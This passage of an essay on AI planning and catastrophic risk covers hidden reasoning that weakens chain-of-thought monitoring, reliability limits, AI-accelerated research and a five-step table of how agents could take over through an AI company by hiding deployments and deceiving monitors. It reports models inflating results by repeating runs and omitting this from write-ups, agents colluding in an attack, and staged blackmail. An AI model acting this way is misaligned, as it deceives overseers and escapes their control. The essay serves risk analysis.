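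One approach feeds the network's final internal state back in as its next input, without converting it to a word. Researchers at Meta did this in 2024 with a small model called Coconut. On logic puzzles, a single internal state could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model could compare branches before committing to one, leaving no written record of this search.

Another approach is to run the same layers more than once for each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so performs 44 layers' worth of calculation per token. A 2025 experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters let users choose the number of repetitions. Its scores on everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight, but its scores on mathematics and programming improved with more. These looped models can still write out an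 ordinary chain of thought, so looping adds unwritten calculation without removing written reasoning.

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model loops some of its layers. OpenAI has not confirmed this. *What is neuralese?* cites the report and treats the design as a partial move to neuralese, although the model still needs natural language. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) describes Astra as doing more of its thinking "off the scratchpad". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of calculation in its current leading models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That is consistent with a modest loop, but not with hundreds of hidden cycles before each word.

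Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but doubts that this explains its less informative reasoning. Better models have long solved problems with fewer tokens. AISI's measurements fit this view, since Astra's horizon without writing was more than eight times Sol's, while Pachocki's limit allows depth to have at most doubled since GPT-4. Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

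If he is right, a ban on neuralese would remove one threat to written reasoning but would not preserve it indefinitely. Reasoning training at first made models easier to oversee, because they had to write down much more of their work. Astra suggests that further gains can reverse some of that benefit, even in a model that still reasons in English. Long plans are still much harder to hide than short decisions. How long that lasts depends on how quickly models become able to handle longer tasks without writing out their reasoning.

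### Could explicit planning make AI safer?

Some researchers think planning could make AI easier to control if developers keep it in a separate component or learn to find it inside the network.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, proposed a design of the first kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system plans with a world model, scores each predicted result with a cost module, and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Designers write some of the costs themselves, and LeCun has since argued that these should include guardrails. A household robot holding a knife would assign a high cost to any plan that swung its arm near a person. LeCun argues that the system could not act outside the guardrails because it chooses every action by minimising the stated costs, whereas users can prompt a language model to behave in ways it was trained to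 avoid.

The main objection is that the system obeys the guardrail as written, and only as far as its world model predicts correctly. Suppose that one candidate plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores well because the guardrail doesn't detect the harm. A planner that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a planner that considers 100,000 almost certainly will. Better search can therefore make an imperfect guardrail less safe. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write cost functions that would make a system care about people. The design is more promising for a robot arm, where engineers can measure distance and force, than for a system that runs a company.

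In a 2022 post subtitled *Just Retarget the Search*, alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes making use of any planning that arises inside a trained network. He supposes that a capable network contains a general search process that can be pointed at different targets, and an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as its user's intentions. With good enough tools for reading networks, developers could find both and make that concept the target of the search. If this worked, the general planning ability that worries pessimists would make a system easier to correct, because one change would redirect everything it did.

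A 2023 experiment by Turner and colleagues shows the idea on a tiny scale. In a network that guided a mouse through mazes to cheese, they found internal numbers that tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of these numbers, they could often draw the mouse to a different part of the maze.

But a capable network may not have a single search process with one replaceable target. The planning that researchers have found in chess, Sokoban and poetry is specific to each task, and a language model's behaviour may depend on many habits and partial goals. Even if developers found the target and replaced it with the network's concept of a user's intentions, that concept might be accurate only in familiar situations. A strong search could then find plans that satisfied the concept but that no user would accept, just as it could with LeCun's guardrails.

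Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of services, each with a bounded task. To build a railway, for instance, several systems could propose competing designs and others could look for faults. People would choose a design, and further systems would carry out separate parts of it with fixed budgets and deadlines. A planning service would finish when it delivered its plan, so it would not need a lasting goal about what happened to the railway.

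Competition is the biggest obstacle to this proposal. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act on their own will outperform those that only advise, partly because they don't have to wait for people and can choose what to learn next. The demand for agents that work unsupervised suggests that a company that asks people to approve each stage may lose business to one that doesn't.

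Bounded services may also fail to stay separate, as when hundreds of the July agents worked together. Drexler argued in 2022 that people could prevent such collusion by using systems that were trained differently and knew little about one another, and by rewarding them for exposing each other's faults. The July agents were a poor test of that arrangement because nearly all of them ran on the same model and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate. A company that runs thousands of copies of its best model gets little of the diversity that Drexler's safeguard depends on.

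## What stands between a capable planner and a catastrophe?

To cause a catastrophe, an AI system that has an unintended goal and hides its plans would still have to carry out a long plan against opposition, in a world it only partly understands, starting without money or legal authority. Sceptics consider each of these conditions a serious obstacle. Some of them would also hold back a person who used AI to do harm.

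### Capable but unreliable

Aviation and nuclear engineers require more of a machine than a high average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply those engineers' standards to AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They assess whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small disturbances, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it fails. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and on general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general assistant tasks.

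Their measure of an agent's consistency on a repeated task is (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. Two agents with the same accuracy can score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores only 0.04. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it does well, but can't predict which attempts the second will fail.

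Newer models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they were barely more consistent. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one agent program for each, so another program might have produced different results.

*AI's Reliability Gap* (Witkin, 2026) gathers ten more benchmarks with similar results. On tax problems, the best model was right on 78% of single attempts, but it solved only 29% of problems five times out of five. Purely random failures would produce almost the same figure (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29). On a set of banking tasks, the best model succeeded on 37% of single attempts and got 21% of tasks right four times in a row. Random failures would produce about 2%, so the model mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks each time.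 In another test, models completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but no more than 24% when they had to notice that something was missing and ask for it.

Witkin concludes that systems this erratic will not carry out the thousands or millions of precise, high-stakes actions that a takeover would require. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, makes a similar argument about particular scenarios. An AI that ran a secret criminal enterprise would have to avoid mistakes for months or years, and one that pretended to be loyal would have to keep pretending until it could manage without people. Companies already limit how far they rely on agents. Skorburg cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of the deployed agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

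Pessimists can answer that capability eventually brings reliability, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect system but point out that current agents are far from perfect. But progress is fast. When a researcher at Epoch AI first tried to hand his own work to AI, it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models later met 65% of the marking criteria on a broader set of the organisation's tasks.

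An attacker may not need consistency. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row, which matters when one mistake exposes the plan. But it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, which is enough if failures have little consequence. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents could fail without ending the attack. Unreliability is therefore a strong obstacle to plans that depend on long secrecy, but a weak one to attacks that agents can repeat unnoticed. Defenders can strengthen the obstacle by investigating failed attempts.

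### What thinking longer cannot supply

Even a perfectly reliable planner could not foresee everything. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) identifies two limits that apply even to very advanced AI. One is the explosion in the number of combinations of actions, evidence and explanations that a planner might have to consider. The other is deep uncertainty, where the information that would settle a question is missing or nobody knows which possibilities to consider. More computation can reduce the first problem, but it can't supply missing information.

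Chaotic systems, such as the weather, show how hard this limit can be, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days and a forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its original size, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the measurements then adds less than a week. Once a planner's calculations are accurate, thinking for longer with the same measurements does not extend the forecast.

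Physical experiments impose another delay. If a laboratory project spends nine tenths of its time waiting for cells to grow, a system that did all the thinking instantly would shorten it by only a tenth. Better planning may still reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing more informative ones, even if each takes just as long. Someone with 64 possible explanations might need 63 experiments to rule them out one at a time, but only six if each experiment eliminated half of those left.

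In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who also co-wrote the reliability study, apply the idea of limited foresight to politics. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions matter for catastrophic risk because a system that could reliably foresee how governments would react, or talk officials into helping it, would face much less resistance.

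A planner doesn't need perfect foresight to beat its opponents, though. Chess programs win without calculating to the end of the game, because they calculate further ahead than the other player and recalculate after each move. Pilditch distinguishes optimal reasoning about an uncertain future, which he thinks has a ceiling, from reasoning that is merely better than a person's. In 2024 he saw no positive evidence that AI had surpassed people at this, but he considered it very feasible.

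Limits on foresight make some plans much less plausible than others. They are a serious obstacle to a single elaborate scheme that depends on predicting society years ahead or on inventing a weapon without laboratory work. They are a smaller obstacle to a plan that keeps several options open and adjusts as events unfold, and they matter least for attacks on software, where an agent can test thousands of ideas quickly and see at once which ones work.

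### From ability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that ability does not automatically bring power. A new AI method has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change around it. Each stage is usually slower than the one before. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, banks and governments will want evidence from low-stakes work before they trust a system with riskier tasks. In a follow-up later in 2025, they explained that calling AI "normal" did not mean it was trivial or predictable. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly.

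Witkin cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 software developers. Coding agents increased the developers' coding activity by 180%, but product releases rose by only 30% and use of the resulting apps did not noticeably change. Software developers adopted AI early and face fewer barriers than most workers, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole gap between ability and effect.

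On this view, people can also control a system they don't fully trust by limiting its permissions, monitoring it, auditing its work and shutting it down when it behaves oddly, much as they control employees and industrial machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI. Their proposals don't require proof that a model has good goals, which is an advantage because researchers can infer little about goals from behaviour.

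Institutions can also act quickly when alarmed. Witkin cites the Trump administration's 2026 suspension of access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which he thinks will remind forecasters that governments can change the course of AI. He expected the suspension to make companies more cautious about releasing stronger models. But Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the intervention did not stop progress for long.

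Better planning also helps defenders. A company has its own source code and can search it before release for the flaws an attacker would use, though the attacker needs only one that the company missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the company first uses AI to find and repair 90 of the flaws, that chance drops to 40%, and if it repairs 99, the chance drops to 5%.

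Slow adoption limits defensive AI as well as dangerous AI. A hospital that takes years to trust an AI assistant may take just as long to replace its old, insecure equipment, and attackers don't face the same delay. The balance between attack and defence also varies by field. Engineers can send a software repair to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than a virus takes to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of their policy advice, but governments have to build and pay for it before any attack happens.

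### A route through the AI company

Pessimists reply that a system could avoid most of these obstacles by gaining power through the company that runs it. AI developers adopt their own technology faster than anyone else. They have enormous computing power, and they give their agents access to the code that trains, tests and monitors the next model. Cotra has described such a route to takeover in five steps, each with its own assumptions.

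| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Agents set up a hidden, lasting deployment on the company's computers | They share an aim that a lasting deployment would serve, and can conceal the computing power it uses |
| They disable or deceive the systems meant to find it | They get better at evasion faster than defenders get better at detection |
| The company keeps adding computers and training stronger models, which the agents recruit | New models adopt the group's aims, or the agents can tamper with their training |
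| Staff hand over most operations and AI research to compromised systems | Competition or convenience leads people to stop checking, and no outsider steps in |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the agents seize power | Officials keep no independent fallback, and the agents can hold power once people resist |

The route weakens several of the sceptics' arguments. Its early steps need no laboratory experiments and no adoption outside the company. The agents would not have to foresee the whole plan, because each step increases their options for the next. Developers might also mistake some of the agents' errors for the ordinary cheating they see every week.

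The July agents' teamwork supports parts of the first step. But their goal was to pass a test, and a hidden deployment that kept running after the test would not have helped them pass. Cotra's forecast of more ambitious and deceptive agents extrapolates from a single six-month change, which is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI has changed its safeguards in response to the incident.

The third step is the most speculative. A different model finished a project from the July group's notes, but that falls far short of lasting loyalty to a group. A newly trained model might ignore the notes, report them or pursue some aim of its own. Influencing the new model's training directly would be easier for the agents, so control of research code and training data is a particularly important safeguard.

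Unlike the earlier steps, the last one could be held up by slow adoption, because governments and armies would have to rely on AI so heavily that they could no longer resist it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of adoption to take decades, though militaries might move faster if they feared falling behind a rival. Without that reliance, a group of agents that controlled an AI company would still depend on people for electricity, spare parts and physical security, and those people could cut the agents off once they understood what had happened.

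*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes four ways humanity could survive AI: scientific barriers stop it from becoming extremely powerful, society bans extremely powerful systems, the systems have goals that leave people safe, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each failed half the time and the failures were independent, all four would fail about 6% of the time. If each instead failed one time in ten, the figure would be 0.01%.

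The independence of the safeguards matters more than the exact numbers. Cotra's route is worrying because the compromise of one AI company could damage several safeguards at once. The same agents might tamper with the monitors, the next model's training and the safety research that managers rely on. A company can keep these safeguards separate by using monitors from another developer, giving outsiders independent access, and barring agents from the systems that monitor them.

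### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The route becomes more dangerous if AI accelerates AI research, because people then have less time to notice each step. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the generations take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and even an endless series would fit into 24 months. If each generation cuts the time by only 10%, the endless series would take 120 months. If training runs and experiments take at least three months per generation, the halving stops at the third generation.

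The best evidence on the present speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

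The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

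Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

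METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

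In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or companies could choose to stop. A doubling of speed doesn't show that the extrapolation is right, because making faster progress with AI as a tool is different from making progress without people. Commenters on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's discussion of Anthropic's speed-up point out that faster coding helps only until other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

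Epoch AI tested whether models could do AI research without human researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new way to train language models, with 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. Epoch then compared their methods with a technique that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

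Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their results look better, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's did not mention them.

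Newer models did better but had an advantage, because their training data probably included the published technique. GPT-6 Astra got the best result by partly rebuilding that technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. So implementing a known idea was difficult, as was coming up with a new one. The experiment compared the models with only one human invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

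METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible. A model can save researchers a lot of time on coding and well-defined experiments while people still choose the questions and catch the mistakes. The evidence so far is therefore stronger for shorter warning times than for a company that runs itself. The misleading write-ups are a particular problem for safety, because developers who delegate research on controlling AI to models may get reports that exaggerate how well the safeguards work, even if the models have no plan to take power.

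### When people supply the goal

In misuse, a person supplies the motive and strategy, and the model supplies expertise. Such a project has weaknesses that an independent AI might not have. People who work together leave records of messages and purchases that police can trace, and one person can direct only so much activity. Better AI planning loosens the limit on how much one person can direct, because that person can delegate larger parts of the work and needs fewer accomplices.

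Biology is the most worrying field, because a pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with language models. The novices then attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

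About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success, made little difference or increased it substantially. Only four or five people in each group finished the core set, so the study had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

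The trial is good evidence that excellent answers to biology questions did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025. Much of the difficulty was in hands-on work, which a chatbot can describe but not do. The trial is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might benefit more from help with planning and troubleshooting. The models tested are also out of date, because the longest time horizons have grown many times over since then.

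Developers' more recent judgements are less reassuring, though they rely on tests of models rather than a comparable trial with people. Anthropic sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

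Better AI planning therefore increases this risk most for people who mainly lack planning ability. A skilled group that can't work out why an experiment keeps failing may gain a lot, while someone who can't keep cells alive gains little from a better schedule. Controls on materials, equipment and access to models remain useful in both cases because they don't depend on detecting hidden goals in an AI.

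### Catastrophe without anyone's intending it

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that no person or AI system was trying to cause. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually leave society less able to recover. Skorburg thinks the unreliability of AI agents makes a decisive takeover unlikely but accumulative harm more likely. Organisations rebuild jobs and procedures around unreliable agents to get useful work from them, and may find the change hard to reverse.

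Pilditch explains how misplaced trust could turn small errors into large ones:

1. Leaders ask AI for help with problems that are too complicated for them to judge, such as economic policy or military strategy.
2. The advice is persuasive, and its mistakes are hard to detect, so leaders trust it more and check it less.
3. People get less practice at making such decisions and become less able to correct the AI.
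4. Other organisations see the apparent success and adopt similar systems, which tend to make similar mistakes.
5. The organisations depend on one another, so an error made by all of them at once can spread and grow.

The fourth step can change the risk even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose that 100 banks each ask an independent adviser whether an investment is safe, and each adviser is wrong 5% of the time. About five banks will make the mistake, and it is practically impossible that all 100 will. If every bank instead relies on the same model, with the same error rate, there is a 5% chance that all 100 make the mistake. The financial system could easily survive five banks making it, but all 100 doing so could cause a crisis.

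Most crises of this kind would not meet the definition of catastrophe, because societies recover from bank failures and bad policies. Pilditch's argument becomes relevant to catastrophe when errors are irreversible, as in a nuclear confrontation, or when people have lost the ability to take decisions back. He also assumes that oversight keeps weakening, but visible failures tend to make people more careful. The embarrassing mistakes that Witkin describes at top law firms, for example, serve as warnings and do little harm. Failures in long-term strategy are less useful as warnings, since years may pass before anyone can tell that the advice was wrong.

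On this route, better planning makes the advice more accurate but also encourages people to stop checking it. Suppose an adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and people leave 5% of its recommendations unchecked and catch every error in the rest. Harmful advice then gets through 0.5% of the time. If the adviser's error rate falls to 1% but people leave 80% of its recommendations unchecked, that figure rises to 0.8%. In this example, the better adviser reduces harm only if people keep checking more than half of what it recommends.

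## How do pessimists and sceptics read the same advance?

In November 2023, pessimists and sceptics agreed about what Q* had done and what obstacles it still faced, but disagreed about whether it had brought a catastrophe closer. Enough has happened since to judge both reactions.

### What became of Q*

After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, Reuters reported a possible cause. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) cited two people who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One of the two said that a model from the Q* project, using vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems, only at the level of a schoolchild, but that the results had made researchers very optimistic about what would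 follow.

The evidence for this story was thin. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The Decoder's _OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"_ noted that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. According to Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project_, later reporting did not connect the firing to Q*.

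*Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough*, a forum post from the time, takes the worried view and suggests that scaling up such methods might be the key to planning for increasingly abstract goals. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was unimpressed. He wrote that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning, and that the company had more or less hired Noam Brown, who had built superhuman poker programs, to work on it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* quotes two other sceptics. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, saw no evidence that OpenAI's technology was on a path to "any of the doom scenarios", and thought it unlikely that the company had ideas nobody else had. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute wondered whether getting better at mathematics would make ChatGPT more than a "better code assistant".

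OpenAI announced o1 ten months later. Whether or not o1 grew out of Q*, it showed that the worried readers had been right to take grade-school mathematics seriously. In 2023, Brown had asked how much people would pay in computing costs for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. But the Reuters story contained no evidence of a threat to humanity, and o1 did not pose one.

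Riedl was right that the ideas were not OpenAI's alone, since DeepSeek soon published a method of the same general kind. But a method's familiarity is a poor guide to how much it will achieve, and the sceptics underestimated this one. Lambert's better code assistant did arrive, and its successors are the agents that now work for days.

The more cautious guesses about Q* have proved most accurate. The Decoder wrote that it was probably not a fundamental breakthrough, but likely part of a coming generation of more reliable systems. Understanding AI predicted that language models would be combined with AlphaGo-style search, and pointed out that this would first require a way to check answers automatically. OpenAI had recently paid people to rate 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers later removed much of the need for such ratings.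 However, o1 does not seem to run an explicit search.

### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how AI would progress, and they looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano recorded the result a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%.

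In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had reached the gold-medal standard of 35 points out of 42, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability Christiano had, so he gained what Christiano called one "bit" of credit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally might now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

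Even a one-bit update, which would double the weight given to Yudkowsky, may be too much. One commenter suggested raising it by about 5% instead, because neither he nor Christiano had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Both men had also thought gold unlikely. Both AI models failed to solve the hardest problem, which Christiano had separately given an AI a 4% chance of solving.

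Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly, from 30% to 50%. He listed questions it would not settle, including whether progress is continuous in fields where many people are competing, since few people were then working on machine proofs.

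The case for updating towards a hard takeoff has weakened, because the IMO gold medal may have been on trend. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from o3's time horizon of 20 minutes at an 80% success rate. It allows nine months of progress, including six months for the delay between building a model and releasing it, and assumes that horizons in mathematics double every three months. That gives 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem. However, someone objected in a reply that it is easy to choose such assumptions once the answer is known.

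The forecast could not settle the dispute about catastrophe, because both men took the risk of an AI takeover seriously and a sceptic could have agreed with either figure.

### What each view expects of a planning gain

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger begins once an AI is powerful enough that an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Below that threshold, it is also too weak to resist people who want to change its goals. Engineers can test their safety methods only below the threshold, but the methods have to work above it on the first try. On this view, people can learn something from a planning gain about when AI will cross the threshold, but little about whether they will survive it, because Yudkowsky and Soares already think that AI built with current methods would almost certainly have the wrong goals.

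Some pessimists don't think slow progress would help much. They compare AI to captive dragons, which would roast their captors once grown, however long that took. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the dragon comparison is no evidence about whether gradual growth makes a creature easier to tame. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that a system can be far from powerless and still far from able to defeat humanity. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through this same range and that people can find and fix problems on the way.

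This is a good objection to a sharp threshold, but it assumes that the problems people fix early resemble the later ones. Carlsmith's point about incentives is a reason to doubt that, because a system that cooperates only because it expects to lose will look safe until it expects to win. Developers would then learn little about that change from correcting weaker systems.

Christiano expects AI progress to be continuous and to come with warnings. He thinks large jumps are unusual where many people are trying to improve something, so AI systems that cause serious but limited harm should appear before any that could take over. Economic growth should also visibly speed up. In the discussion of the Olympiad forecast, Yudkowsky said he thought a doubling of the world economy within four years, before the world ends, was likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. That would take growth of about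 19% a year. On Christiano's view, each planning gain is a chance to measure the danger and respond, and the incidents of July 2026 look like the kind of warning he expected. His view doesn't guarantee safety, because people still have to act on the warnings.

Sceptics expect AI to be an ordinary technology whose faults can be fixed in ordinary ways. Barnett and his co-authors note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that OpenAI achieved this by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it. They consider reward hacking a plausible future risk because it already happens, but see a huge difference between that and human extinction. On this reading, a better planner will have new faults, which developers will fix as they appear. The July attack on Hugging Face fits their prediction about the kind of fault to expect, but it also showed that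 this fault could do much more damage than before.

Some people who worry about AI instead think humanity was lucky in the order in which AI's abilities arrived. Language models could write essays and pass professional exams years before they could pursue a goal for a week. If broad knowledge had arrived together with long-range planning, people would have had no time to study systems that had the knowledge but couldn't yet plan. These people also think humanity may have wasted that time.

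The same history can also look like an overhang, meaning a stock of abilities that exists before there is a system to use it. A system that acquires long-term goals today would not have to learn biology or programming first, because existing models could supply that knowledge. On either reading, a gain in planning matters more than an equal gain in, say, translation, because planning was the missing ability. The overhang is less worrying if planning improves slowly enough for people to see what each new combination of abilities can do.

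### How far one result should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the rational size of an update. It works most simply with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the pessimists are right ÷ chance if they are wrong)

Suppose a result is twice as likely if the pessimists are right as if they are wrong. Someone who gives the pessimists' view a probability of 50% starts with odds of 1 to 1. The result changes these to 2 to 1, which is 67%. Someone who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 2 to 99, or about 2%. Both accepted the same evidence and reasoned correctly, but they end up 65 percentage points apart.

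| Starting probability | After one such result | After three | After seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 93% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 56% |

The person who started at 1% would need seven independent results of this strength to think the pessimists are more likely right than wrong. Seven high scores from one new model would not be enough, because they share a cause. Once a reader knows the model is good at mathematics, its score on a second mathematics test adds little evidence.

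People also disagree about the likelihood ratio. For a pure gain in capability it may be close to 1, because Yudkowsky, Christiano and many sceptics all expect AI to keep improving, so such a gain should not change anyone's view of the risk. A case of agents deceiving their developers for days probably has a higher ratio, although someone who blames broken tasks and weak containment will set it lower. To make progress, the two sides need results to which they assign very different probabilities beforehand, and some forecasters have worked together to find questions about such results.

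### Counting a result and its opposite

A result and its opposite cannot both support the same view, though the view may be compatible with either. Suppose someone gives the pessimists a 30% chance of being right. She thinks a new model has an 80% chance of misbehaving in a certain test if they are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. If the model misbehaves, her estimate should rise from 30% to about 46%. If it behaves well, her estimate should fall to 12.5%. She gives misbehaviour a 52% chance overall, so the average of the two new estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 30%. If she expected to be more worried after the test whatever the result, her 30% estimate would already be too low.

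Pessimists break this rule when they treat misbehaviour as proof of bad goals and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding them. Barnett and his co-authors accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something close to this. In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in staged scenarios, cheating on coding tasks and other failures as what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Yet they treat friendly behaviour as very weak evidence of good goals, since developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness, since a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

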